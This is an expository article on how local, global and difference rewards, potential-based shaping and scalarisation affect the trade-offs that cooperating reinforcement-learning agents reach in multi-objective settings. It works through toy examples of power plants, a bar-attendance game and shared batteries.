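# Local, global and difference rewards: how dividing reward among cooperating agents affects the trade-offs they reach

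## The choice of reward when several agents share one system

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Most versions give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent is given no correct answers to learn from, so nothing else in training makes up for what the reward leaves out.

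When a system is too big or too spread out for one agent, engineers can give each generator, traffic light or robot its own agent and let all the agents learn at once. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual model, the stochastic game. It consists of the agents, the possible states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state after all the agents act. Both the next state and each agent's reward can depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. So an action that earned an agent a high reward earlier may earn it a low one later because the other agents have changed their policies.

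When one owner runs the whole system, the owner can write every agent's reward function. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which reward functions will lead the individual agents to produce a high "world utility", a function that rates the behaviour of the entire system. Their standard example of failure is the tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource but their combined use leaves everyone worse off. They also compare the designer with an antitrust regulator, who has to add incentives for people who already have goals, whereas artificial agents start with no goals and the designer chooses all of them.

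### Several objectives at once

A single number rarely describes how well a system is doing. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of electricity generation, where cheap sources damage the environment and cleaner ones cost more. In such problems, both the reward and the value of a policy are vectors, lists with one entry per objective. Given two vectors, one is not necessarily better than the other overall. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so improving one objective from any point on the front means worsening another.

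Rădulescu and colleagues also describe two commuters who make the same journey. A taxi takes 10 minutes and costs 20, or 10 each if both commuters choose it and split the fare. The train takes 30 minutes and costs 5 each. Sharing a taxi dominates taking one alone, but neither the shared taxi nor the train dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much a commuter values time relative to money.

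Scalarisation answers that by turning the vector into one number. Linear scalarisation does it with a weighted sum,

$$r_{+} = \sum_{c} w_c\, r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is the score on objective $c$ and the weights $w_c$ are non-negative and usually add up to 1. For the commuter, with weight $w$ on cost and $1-w$ on time, the shared taxi has a weighted burden of 10 and the train one of $30-25w$. The train wins only once $w$ passes 0.8. Moving the weight on cost from 0.1 to 0.7 changes nothing at all, and moving it from 0.79 to 0.81 changes everything.

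A designer who sets weights therefore cannot count on proportionate results. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) make the same point about a power system in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, where an engineer cannot double the average output simply by doubling the reward for output. They describe the usual practice as a "semi-blind manual process", in which engineers guess at a reward function, watch what the agent does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks acceptable.

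Product scalarisation multiplies the scores instead, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\lambda} = \prod_{c} r_c .$$

Yliniemi and Tumer (2014), in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the product of the scores with their weighted sum. They call the product a hypervolume reward because the product of two scores is the area of a rectangle with those scores as its side lengths.

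A weighted sum and a product can pick different outcomes. Suppose a system can reach three outcomes, with rescaled scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. If the weights sum to 1, the middle outcome always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while at least one of the extremes scores 0.5 or more, so no weighted sum selects the middle. The product does select it, because the middle outcome's scores multiply to 0.16 and those of the extremes multiply to 0. Yliniemi (2014) notes in *Considerations for Multiagent Multi-Objective Systems* that a weighted sum cannot find the concave (inward-bending) parts of a front, so a designer who relies on one may never learn that those compromises exist.

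A policy that picks each extreme half of the time partly solves this problem. It averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the middle outcome on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues note that, if policies may randomise in this way, mixtures of the outcomes that weighted sums can find are enough to build the whole front. But the user may not be content with an average, because on any single occasion the mixture still delivers nothing on one objective. Hayes and colleagues doubt, for example, that patients would accept a random choice of medicine. The order of averaging and scalarising makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it does with a product. Here the product of the averages is 0.25, while the average of the products is 0.

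In a large system nobody knows the true Pareto front, so experimenters estimate it with the non-dominated set, the outcomes that no other outcome found so far dominates. To compare two such sets they commonly use the hypervolume. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) defines this as the volume of objective space that a set covers relative to a reference point. With two objectives it is an area. For example, with a reference point of cost 20 and time 40, the shared taxi covers a rectangle of 10 by 30, or 300, and the train covers one of 15 by 10, or 150. The rectangles overlap by 100, so the set has a hypervolume of 350. If the reference time were 30 minutes instead of 40, the train would add nothing to the hypervolume.

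Hypervolume measures the quality of a set of outcomes, but it does not measure which outcome the agents reach under a particular weighting. A method can produce an excellent set and still, when a designer weights the objectives equally, lead the agents to an outcome that heavily favours one of them.

### Local, global and difference rewards

When several agents share one system, the designer must choose how to reward each agent on the objectives. Researchers compare local, global and difference rewards. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) defines these in much the same terms as Yliniemi and Tumer do.

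A local reward, $L_i$, depends only on the part of the system that agent $i$ runs or observes. It responds directly to what the agent does, so the agent can learn from it quickly, but it does not reflect the agent's effects on the others. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in hospitals, where agents rewarded only for their own queues divert patients to neighbouring wards.

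A global reward, $G(z)$, is the performance of the whole system, where $z$ stands for the states and actions of all the agents. Every agent receives the same reward, so none can gain by making the system worse. But the reward mixes each agent's own effect with everyone else's, so an agent that makes a mistake while its neighbours improve can still receive a higher reward.

In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) call the choice between global and individual rewards a "reward dilemma". In their setting, the global reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, and the noise in what each agent learns from it grows with the number of agents. Individual rewards avoid that noise and often allow faster learning, but the agents may settle on behaviour that is poor for the group. When judging an agent's action, Le and Ta's method counts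 another agent's reward only from the moment the action could have affected it. They prove a bound on the experience needed by the ordinary method, which grows at least with the cube of the number of agents. Where agents barely affect one another, the bound for their method grows roughly with the square.

A difference reward, $D_i$, tries to keep the purpose of the global reward and remove most of the noise:

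$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i} \cup c_i).$$

Here $z_{-i}$ is everything in $z$ that does not involve agent $i$, and $c_i$ is a fixed stand-in for the agent. The second term is the counterfactual, the performance the system would have had if the agent had been absent or had taken some default action. Subtracting it leaves the agent's own contribution. For a task where robotic rovers explore a plain, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024), in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, suggest a rover that never leaves its starting position as the default. When there are several objectives, Mannion and colleagues compute a difference for each one and then scalarise the results.

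Because the agent cannot influence the counterfactual, subtracting it does not change the designer's ranking of the agent's actions. However, someone has to know or estimate what $G$ would have been in a situation that never occurred. This may take one more line of arithmetic in a simulation, but it is much harder in a working hospital.

### Three plants and a reserve

An invented example shows what each reward does. Three power plants serve a demand of 3 units. Each runs either low, producing nothing, or high, producing 1 unit, and a reserve plant covers any shortfall. A unit from one of the three plants costs 2 and emits 1, while a unit from the reserve costs 3 and emits 5. The designer gives cost and emissions equal weights of 0.5. The global reward is the negative of their weighted sum, since the aim is to reduce both.

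| Plants running high | Total cost | Total emissions | Global reward G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 15 | −12 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | −9.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | −7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −4.5 |

The last row gives the best outcome. Each plant that switches from low to high saves 1 in cost and 4 in emissions, a gain of 2.5 at equal weights.

With a local reward, each plant's reward is computed from its own cost and emissions. A plant that runs high receives −(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = −1.5. A plant that runs low receives 0, because no plant's reward includes the reserve's costs and emissions. Every plant therefore runs low, and the system ends up in the first row. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, since no plant gains by changing its behaviour alone.

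Under the global reward, running high is always worth 2.5 more than running low if the other plants' choices stay fixed, but during learning those choices change. A plant receives −7 when it runs low while both others run high, and −9.5 when it runs high while both others run low, so comparing those two occasions would wrongly suggest that running low is better. With three plants, enough repetition corrects this error. With 100 plants, a demand of 100, and the other 99 still choosing at random, the others' choices move the global reward by about 12.4 in a typical round (one standard deviation), five times the 2.5 that the plant itself controls.

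The difference reward here uses running low as the default. If all three plants run high, $G$ is −4.5. If one of them had run low instead, $G$ would have been −7. That plant therefore earns +2.5 for running high, and this is the same whatever the other two plants do. A plant that runs low matches the default and earns 0, so all three learn to run high. A different default would change the rewards but not the choice. If the default were running high, a plant would earn 0 for running high and −2.5 for running low.

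At the designer's weights, a unit from the reserve is a burden of 4 and a unit from an ordinary plant is a burden of 1.5. The 2.5 is the difference between them. The difference reward adds 4 for the reserve unit the plant made unnecessary and subtracts 1.5 for the unit the plant produced. The local reward subtracts the 1.5 but does not add the 4.

This is why adjusting the weights does not help. With weights $w_c$ on cost and $w_e$ on emissions, a locally rewarded plant receives $-(2w_c + w_e)$ for running high and 0 for running low. No non-negative weights make running high the better choice. A designer who saw emissions of 15 would probably raise the weight on emissions, perhaps to 0.9, but the plants would still run low because running high would earn them −1.1. The designer could repeat the watching and adjusting that Hayes and colleagues describe indefinitely without fixing this, because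 the problem lies in which effects the reward counts. An extra reward for each unit produced would fix it, if it came to more than 1.5 at the original weights. But to set that extra reward sensibly, the designer has to know what the reserve costs and emits, which a purely local reward leaves out.

Local rewards also harm the two objectives unequally. Compared with the best outcome, cost rises from 6 to 9 and emissions rise from 3 to 15, because a reserve unit costs 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one and emits 5 times as much. When local rewards shift work to another part of the system, the objective on which that part performs worst worsens most, even if the designer weighted all objectives equally.

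In one respect the example is too easy. Running all three plants high is best for both cost and emissions, so the Pareto front has a single point and the local reward causes plain waste. A true conflict appears if the reserve is cheap as well as dirty. Let a reserve unit cost 1 instead of 3. All plants low now gives cost 3 and emissions 15, all plants high gives cost 6 and emissions 3, and neither dominates the other. At equal weights the designer should still prefer all high, because each switch adds 1 to cost and removes 4 from emissions. Difference rewards lead there, at +1.5 for each plant. Local rewards lead to all low, which is the outcome a designer would choose only with a weight above 0.8 on cost. (That this is also the commuter's threshold is a coincidence.)

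This second version appears to work. The agents have reached a point on the Pareto front, and that point would add to the hypervolume of any set that included it. The stated weights are still 0.5 and 0.5. An observer can detect the problem only by comparing the outcome with the weights, which shows that the system is behaving as if someone had asked for a different trade-off.

The reserve plant resembles part of the simulated power station that Mannion and colleagues study, where a "slack" generator makes up any shortfall left by nine others. Research on systems with several agents and several objectives is still fairly young. In *MOMALAND*, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) published what they describe as the first public collection of test problems for such systems. They observe that people often avoid combining the two features by fixing a trade-off in advance or handing every decision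 to one agent. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes cooperative work of this kind as being at an early stage.

Xia and Herrmann (2026) point out in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a preference for the team specifies the overall trade-off but does not directly determine how each agent should contribute to it. A designer sets weights for the whole system, but the agents follow only the rewards they receive. To check whether the system's behaviour matches the intended weighting, an experimenter has to record each objective for the entire system, work out which outcome the weights would have selected, and compare the two. With three plants, this takes a table of four rows. With a hundred learning agents, the best outcome is usually unknown, so the experimenter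 has to use the best one that any method has found.

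## Theory: which rewards point agents towards the system's goal

In the three-plant example, the difference reward led every plant to the outcome the designer wanted, while the local reward led them all away from it. Wolpert and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, developed a general theory of why this happens, which they later called the theory of collectives. It rests on two properties of a reward, alignment and learnability. An agent's reward is aligned if a change in the agent's action raises it exactly when that change raises the global reward. The reward is learnable if it responds strongly to the agent's own actions compared with those of other agents.

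### Alignment

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define alignment by comparing two situations that differ only in what one agent does. Let $a_i$ and $a_i'$ be two actions open to agent $i$, and let $a_{-i}$ be the actions of all the others. The rewards $R_i$ are aligned if, for every agent and every such comparison,

$$R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

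Their word for this is "factored". The global reward meets the condition trivially, because setting $R_i = G$ makes the two sides identical.

A simpler condition, that any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise $G$, is too weak. Rewards that add up to $G$ always meet it. Wolpert and Tumer use rush-hour traffic to show the problem. Suppose each driver's reward is how quickly they get home, and $G$ is the sum of those rewards. A change that got everyone home sooner would raise $G$, but each driver can change only their own driving, and something that saves one driver a minute may delay the others by far more in total.

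Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors, and $G$ is the total over the seven nights. $G$ is highest when six agents attend on each of six nights and the remaining 132 attend on the seventh.

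One local reward divides each night's value equally among its visitors, so the agents' rewards add up to $G$. On a night with $x$ visitors, each receives $e^{-x/6}$. This is larger on emptier nights, so the agents spread out until all seven nights are overcrowded. In a typical run, the system earned 3.25 a week. With a difference reward that used staying away as the default, the agents found the best arrangement and earned 13.05.

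Under difference rewards, the 132 agents on the packed night have no incentive to leave. Each adds almost nothing there, so its reward is about 0. If one moved to a night with six visitors, it would lower that night's value by about 0.03, and its reward would be about -0.03. Under equal division, the same move would raise its reward from almost nothing to 0.31, so it would move, as would many others.

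### Learnability

Agents that received $G$ itself also reached the best arrangement, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues blame dilution of the reward by the large number of agents, and learnability is their measure of it. In words,

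$$\text{learnability of } R_i = \frac{\text{typical change in } R_i \text{ when agent } i \text{ alone acts differently}}{\text{typical change in } R_i \text{ when all the others act differently}}.$$

When learnability is defined by rates of change, its value depends on the units of the actions, so it means little except as a comparison between two rewards in the same situation. In the bar problem, the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as $G$.

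With 100 power plants, the other 99 moved $G$ by about 12.4 a round, while each plant controls only 2.5. With $N$ plants and a demand of $N$, the noise from the others is about $1.25\sqrt{N-1}$. If a plant tries each of two settings $n$ times to learn which is better, the difference between the two averages has an error of $1.25\sqrt{N-1}\times\sqrt{2/n}$. For the plant's own effect of 2.5 to be twice that error, $n$ must be $2(N-1)$.

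| Plants | Effect of own choice on G | Noise from the others | Trials of each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12.4 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 1,998 |

With the difference reward, one trial of each setting is enough, because the other plants' contributions cancel completely. The table also makes $G$ look better than it would if the other plants were learning, because it assumes they are not. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states that a shared reward can lead to poor policies even with a few agents.

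### Subtracting what the agent cannot affect

The difference reward belongs to a large family. Take $G$ and subtract any quantity $h$ that does not depend on agent $i$'s action:

$$R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - h(a_{-i}).$$

To compare two actions of agent $i$, hold the other agents' actions fixed. Then $h$ is the same number in both cases and drops out:

$$R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

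The reward is therefore aligned whatever $h$ the designer chooses. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call every reward of this form a difference utility. The choice of $h$ affects only how easily agents can learn from the reward. Setting $h = 0$ gives $G$ with all its noise, while a good $h$ rises and falls with the other agents' actions.

Two choices of $h$ have names. The "wonderful life utility" is the difference reward $D$ under its original name, which refers to Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The "aristocrat utility" subtracts the average of $G$ over everything the agent might have done:

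$$AU_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} f(b)\, G(b, a_{-i}),$$

where $f(b)$ is the weight given to action $b$. For a plant equally likely to run high or low, the aristocrat utility is +1.25 for high and −1.25 for low, where the wonderful life utility gives +2.5 and 0. The gap is 2.5 in both.

Tumer and Wolpert find that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility is the most learnable difference utility. Computing it requires averaging over all the agent's alternatives, which can be hard. They tested it on a problem where each agent decides whether to include one faulty sensor in a group whose errors should cancel out. With 100 sensors, agents rewarded with $G$ had trouble learning, and agents with the aristocrat utility did best. As the number of sensors grew to 1,000, random selection also improved because there were more combinations to draw on. Only the aristocrat utility improved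 faster than random selection, even though the wonderful life utility is just as well aligned.

The choice of default can matter a great deal. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each choose three of four music formats and are happier when their friends choose the same ones. They compared a default in which the person chooses no format with one in which the person chooses all four. The no-format version performed much worse. It is close to the Groves mechanism, a scheme in economics that pays people for what they add to the total.

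A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own action. Tumer and Wolpert note that in general a system cannot give every agent such a reward and also be aligned. In the bar problem, whether Tuesday is a good choice depends on how many others go that night, so a reward that didn't depend on their choices would sometimes lead an agent to the wrong night. The power plants' rewards can be both perfectly learnable and aligned only because each plant's effect on $G$ is the same whatever the others do.

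| Reward | Aligned? | Learnability | Result in the bar problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, L | Only where effects on the rest of the system never reverse the ranking of actions | Usually high | A quarter of the best total |
| Global, G | Yes | Low, and lower with each added agent | Best total after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference, D | Yes, for a single decision | Usually high | Best total more than 30 times sooner |

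Agents sometimes perform better with a reward that is less aligned with the system's goal. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) had four agents search a large grid for points worth observing, and the agents did better with local rewards than with difference rewards. They seldom got in one another's way, so misalignment did little harm, and each agent could see clearly from its local reward which of its own moves had worked.

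### The order-preservation theorem

In the theory above, $G$ is a single number, but a designer who cares about both cost and emissions needs to know whether difference rewards still work when $G$ is a vector. In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer (2015) proved for two players and one objective that difference rewards preserve the ranking of each player's actions and the location of the Nash equilibria. Mannion and colleagues extended the result in 2018 to any number of agents and objectives.

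Their proof takes one objective $c$ and one state $s$, and holds every other agent's action fixed. Suppose that agent $i$'s action $a_i^1$ does better on that objective than $a_i^2$:

$$G_c(s, a_{-i} \cup a_i^1) > G_c(s, a_{-i} \cup a_i^2).$$

The counterfactual for this objective, $K_c$, is the same number whichever action agent $i$ takes, so subtracting it from both sides leaves the inequality true:

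$$G_c(s, a_{-i} \cup a_i^1) - K_c > G_c(s, a_{-i} \cup a_i^2) - K_c.$$

The left side is the difference reward for $a_i^1$ and the right side is the one for $a_i^2$. The same step works for each objective. Mannion and colleagues conclude that any property that depends only on the order of rewards stays the same when $D$ replaces $G$, including whether an action belongs to a Nash equilibrium and whether it is Pareto optimal.

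They assume that states and actions are discrete, and that the current state and joint action fully determine the next state. The subtraction also works for continuous actions. In a system with chance events, it works for averages, provided the agent's action does not change the average of the counterfactual.

The subtraction also preserves more than the order. The gap between two actions is the same under $D$ as under $G$ on every objective, so a switch that adds 1 to system cost and removes 4 from system emissions appears in the agent's reward as exactly that. An agent that applies the designer's weights to these differences makes the trade the designer would make in its place. (Rescaling the objectives separately, or multiplying them instead of adding, can spoil this.)

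### One agent at a time

The theorem ranks one agent's actions when the other agents' actions stay fixed. If several agents change their actions at once, an agent's difference reward can fall even though $G$ rises. Suppose two rovers can observe two sites, one worth 5 and one worth 3, and a second visit to a site adds nothing. If rover A observes the better site and rover B stays idle, $G$ and A's difference reward are both 5. If B instead observes the better site and A the other, $G$ rises to 8 but A's difference reward falls to 3. This does not contradict the theorem, because both rovers changed their actions.

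The theorem also does not remove bad equilibria. If no agent can raise $G$ by acting alone, no agent can raise its difference reward by acting alone either, so the system can stay where it is, however poor the outcome. This is clearest in tasks that need two agents to move simultaneously.

Suppose two power plants share a carbon-capture unit. Connecting to it adds 2 to a plant's cost. The unit works only if both plants connect, and it then cuts emissions by 20. Cost and emissions are each weighted 0.5, and each plant's default is to stay unconnected.

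| Plants connected | Added cost | Emissions removed | Change in G | D for a connected plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none connected |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | +8 | +9 |

A plant that connects alone receives nothing on emissions and loses 1 on cost, so it learns to disconnect. The state with neither plant connected is a Nash equilibrium under $G$ and, by the theorem, also under $D$.

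Connecting neither plant costs less but pollutes more than connecting both, so neither outcome dominates the other. Equal weights clearly favour connecting both, and a designer would choose to connect neither only with a weight on cost above about 0.83. Yet agents with perfectly aligned rewards can settle on connecting neither even when the designer has set both weights to 0.5.

Changing the weights does not remove the equilibrium, because a plant that connects alone loses reward at any positive weight on cost, but it can make the equilibrium easier to leave. If the other plant connects with probability $p$, connecting gives the higher expected reward once $p$ exceeds $w_c / (10 w_e)$, which is 0.1 at equal weights. Agents that have settled on staying out but still act at random 5% of the time will connect 2.5% of the time, which is too rarely. For this to be enough, the weight on emissions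 would have to exceed 0.8, so the designer would have to set it far above the weight they actually want emissions to have.

Agents that start by choosing at random are more likely to learn to connect, since each at first sees the other connect half the time. But if the same benefit required five plants to connect, the other four would all do so in only one round in sixteen, and connecting would not be worthwhile even at the start.

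The conclusion about Pareto optimality has the same limit. If the captured carbon could be sold for more than the cost of both connections, two connected plants would beat two unconnected ones on both objectives. But staying out would still be each plant's Pareto-optimal action as long as the other stayed out.

Colby and Tumer looked for conditions in which difference rewards help with such problems. They model learning with replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the current average. Their difference reward subtracts the average payoff over the agent's own actions and adds a constant to keep the numbers positive. They prove that when the best action's payoff is currently below the average, that action has a higher probability at the next step under difference rewards than under $G$.

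"Higher" here means that the probability falls more slowly. In the capture unit example, suppose we add 1 to every value of $G$, because the model requires non-negative payoffs, and each plant starts out connecting 5% of the time. After one step, the probability of connecting is 2.4% under $G$ and 4.7% under the difference reward, and both keep falling. The fall is slower because the added constant makes the relative differences between payoffs smaller. The constant would equally slow the rise of a good action that was already ahead. The model also uses exact average payoffs, so it leaves out the noise that difference rewards are best at removing.

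Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari say that good rewards are only part of what a system needs. Learnable rewards help each agent do well on its own reward, and aligned rewards ensure that this also means doing well on $G$, given what the others do. The agents then settle where no single agent's move can raise $G$, but a much better point may be reachable if several agents move at once. To look for such points, they added simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result in order to keep exploring. On a task of packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, agents with the wonderful life utility came within one bin of the best result in 72% of runs with annealing and 64% without it. Agents rewarded with $G$ never did so, with or without annealing. On this task, the choice of reward mattered much more than the extra exploration.

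### Decisions that unfold over time

The theorem also compares rewards within a single state, but most agents learn to maximise a total over many steps. The counterfactual at a later step can depend on what the agent did earlier, and when it does, the subtracted term no longer cancels.

In a system with a generator and a shared battery, the agent that runs the generator can drain the battery in the morning, which lowers $G$ by 1. In the evening the generator meets all the demand, so $G$ is 10 whether the battery is full or empty. Without the generator that evening, $G$ would be 8 with a full battery, which would cover most of the demand, and 0 with an empty one, which would cover none.

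| Morning action | Total G | D in the morning | D in the evening | Total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the battery | 10 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |
| Drain the battery | 9 | −1 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 |

The theorem holds within each step, and draining the battery is the worse morning action under both $G$ and $D$. Over the whole day, however, draining it earns the agent a higher total $D$, because the system then depends on that agent, even though overall performance is slightly worse.

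Devlin and colleagues had already pointed out in 2014 that there must be a task where difference rewards change the Nash equilibria, and the battery task is an example. It does not conflict with Colby and Tumer's result, because their games consist of a single decision.

Wolpert and colleagues' original definition handles this case. As well as replacing the agent's own action, it fixes everything the action influences at any later time, called the agent's "effect set", at a preset value. Here the effect set includes the evening battery. If the designer fixes it at full, the evening counterfactual is 8 whatever happened in the morning, and the totals become 2 for leaving the battery and 1 for draining it.

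They prove that this version is aligned for any deterministic system. The designer doesn't have to work out how the day would have gone without the generator, and the imagined history need not be physically possible, but the designer does have to know what each agent influences. In a tightly connected system, each agent may influence almost everything. The subtracted term then hardly varies with what the other agents do, so it removes little of the noise.

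### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers often know something useful about a task before learning starts, and they can give agents this knowledge by adding a bonus to the reward. A poorly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. Devlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for staying balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus indefinitely.

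Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that seem promising. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses. With $\gamma = 1$, a rider who comes back to the same spot has gained exactly nothing. More generally, the discounted bonuses along any endless path cancel in pairs:

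$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This works like subtracting $h$, but over the whole path rather than for one decision.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this sum to prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) applies the same sum to each objective separately and shows that the Pareto front does not change either. If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the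 final state also remains in the sum. This potential can differ between policies, so the designer has to set it to zero.

Shaping keeps the order of policies the same, so it cannot repair a poor scalarisation. In the 2017 paper's single-agent example, a submarine trades time against treasure on a Pareto front of ten points. The front is largely concave, and with a weighted sum the agent ended up at one of the two extreme points for each of 100 weightings. A helpful potential sped up learning and took the agent through more of the front along the way, but the agent still finished with only those two points.

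Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a shaped agent behaves like an unshaped one whose initial estimates of each state's value include the potential. With several agents, these initial estimates can determine the equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate this with a two-agent game. The first agent can choose a safe route with a payoff of 9. Otherwise, the payoff is 10 if both agents pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. Without shaping, the agents reached the payoff of 10 in 72% of cases. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. With the second potential, the agents still did not learn to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium, but took the safe route, which is. They did learn to mismatch when Devlin and Kudenko instead gave them a bonus for mismatching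 that was not potential-based.

A good potential could therefore help with the capture unit, by making the agents expect more from connecting, but someone has to know in advance which outcome to favour. Devlin and colleagues propose a way to generate the potential automatically, which they call "counterfactual as potential". They set $\Phi(s) = G(s_{-i})$, the performance the system would have in that state without agent $i$, so the agent receives

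$$R_i = G(s') + \gamma\, G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i}).$$

An agent now gains by moving to states in which the others would do well without it. The potential depends on what the other agents are doing, so it changes during learning, but the equilibria stay the same as long as the agent computes a state's potential on entering and reuses that value on leaving. In the battery example with $\gamma = 1$, draining the battery raises the agent's evening reward by 8, as it does under $D$. It also lowers the agent's morning reward by 8, on top of the 1 it takes from $G$, so the agent earns more by leaving the battery alone.

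The counterfactual potential gives up the main advantage of difference rewards, because over a whole episode the agent receives all of $G$, including the noise from other agents. In Devlin and colleagues' tests, agents still learned better with it than with $G$ alone. The researchers also tried adding a hand-made potential to the difference reward $D$, and agents usually learned fastest with this combination. It keeps the equilibria of $D$, which are not always those of $G$, so they recommend the counterfactual potential to designers who need to be sure of keeping the equilibria of $G$.

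## Theory: what happens to the weights on the way to each agent

A designer sets weights for the whole system, but each agent learns from a single number. Three operations produce that number from the objectives and their weights. Differencing subtracts the counterfactual, normalising rescales the objectives to make their scores comparable, and scalarising combines them. The order of these operations and the constants in them can change the exchange rate between objectives, which is how much of one objective an agent will give up to gain a unit of another.

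### Differencing and scalarising

On objective $c$, the agent's contribution is $D_c = G_c - K_c$, the team's score minus the counterfactual. A designer can apply the weights to these contributions, or can scalarise both team scores first and then subtract. With a weighted sum, multiplying out the bracket proves that the two orders give the same reward:

$$\sum_c w_c (G_c - K_c) = \sum_c w_c G_c - \sum_c w_c K_c .$$

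With a product, the order matters. Suppose the team scores (0.6, 0.5) with the agent and (0.5, 0.55) without it.

| Scalarisation | Team with the agent | Team without the agent | Scalarise, then subtract | Subtract, then scalarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.525 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.275 | +0.025 | −0.005 |

The agent raises the team's product, but the product of its differences is negative. Writing each team score as $K_c + D_c$ shows why:

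$$G_1G_2 - K_1K_2 = K_2D_1 + K_1D_2 + D_1D_2 .$$

Multiplying the differences keeps only the last term, which is usually the smallest because one agent changes the team's scores only a little. If a team scores 0.5 on both objectives and an agent adds 0.01 to each, the first two terms add up to 0.01 and the last is 0.0001. The product of differences also rewards an agent that harms both objectives, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

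Yliniemi and Tumer take the difference for each objective, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 to avoid negative numbers, and then multiply. This still changes the exchange rate between objectives. A product of team scores rises most from a gain on the objective with the lowest score. When the team scores 0.9 and 0.1, a small gain on the second objective raises the product nine times as much as an equal gain on the first. After differencing, the multiplied numbers describe the agent's own contributions, so its reward rises most from a gain on the objective to which it contributes least.

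Rescaling the differences before multiplying them can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose the team would score (0.85, 0.10) without the agent, and differences on both objectives range from −0.1 to 0.1 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One action brings the team to (0.90, 0.11) and another brings it to (0.86, 0.13). The second is better by the designer's product, at 0.112 against 0.099. But the rescaled differences are (0.75, 0.55) for the first action and (0.55, 0.65) for the second, so the agent receives a reward of 0.41 for the first and 0.36 for the second. An action that does better on both objectives always receives a higher reward, so the agents may well reach the Pareto front, but at a point that does not maximize the designer's product.

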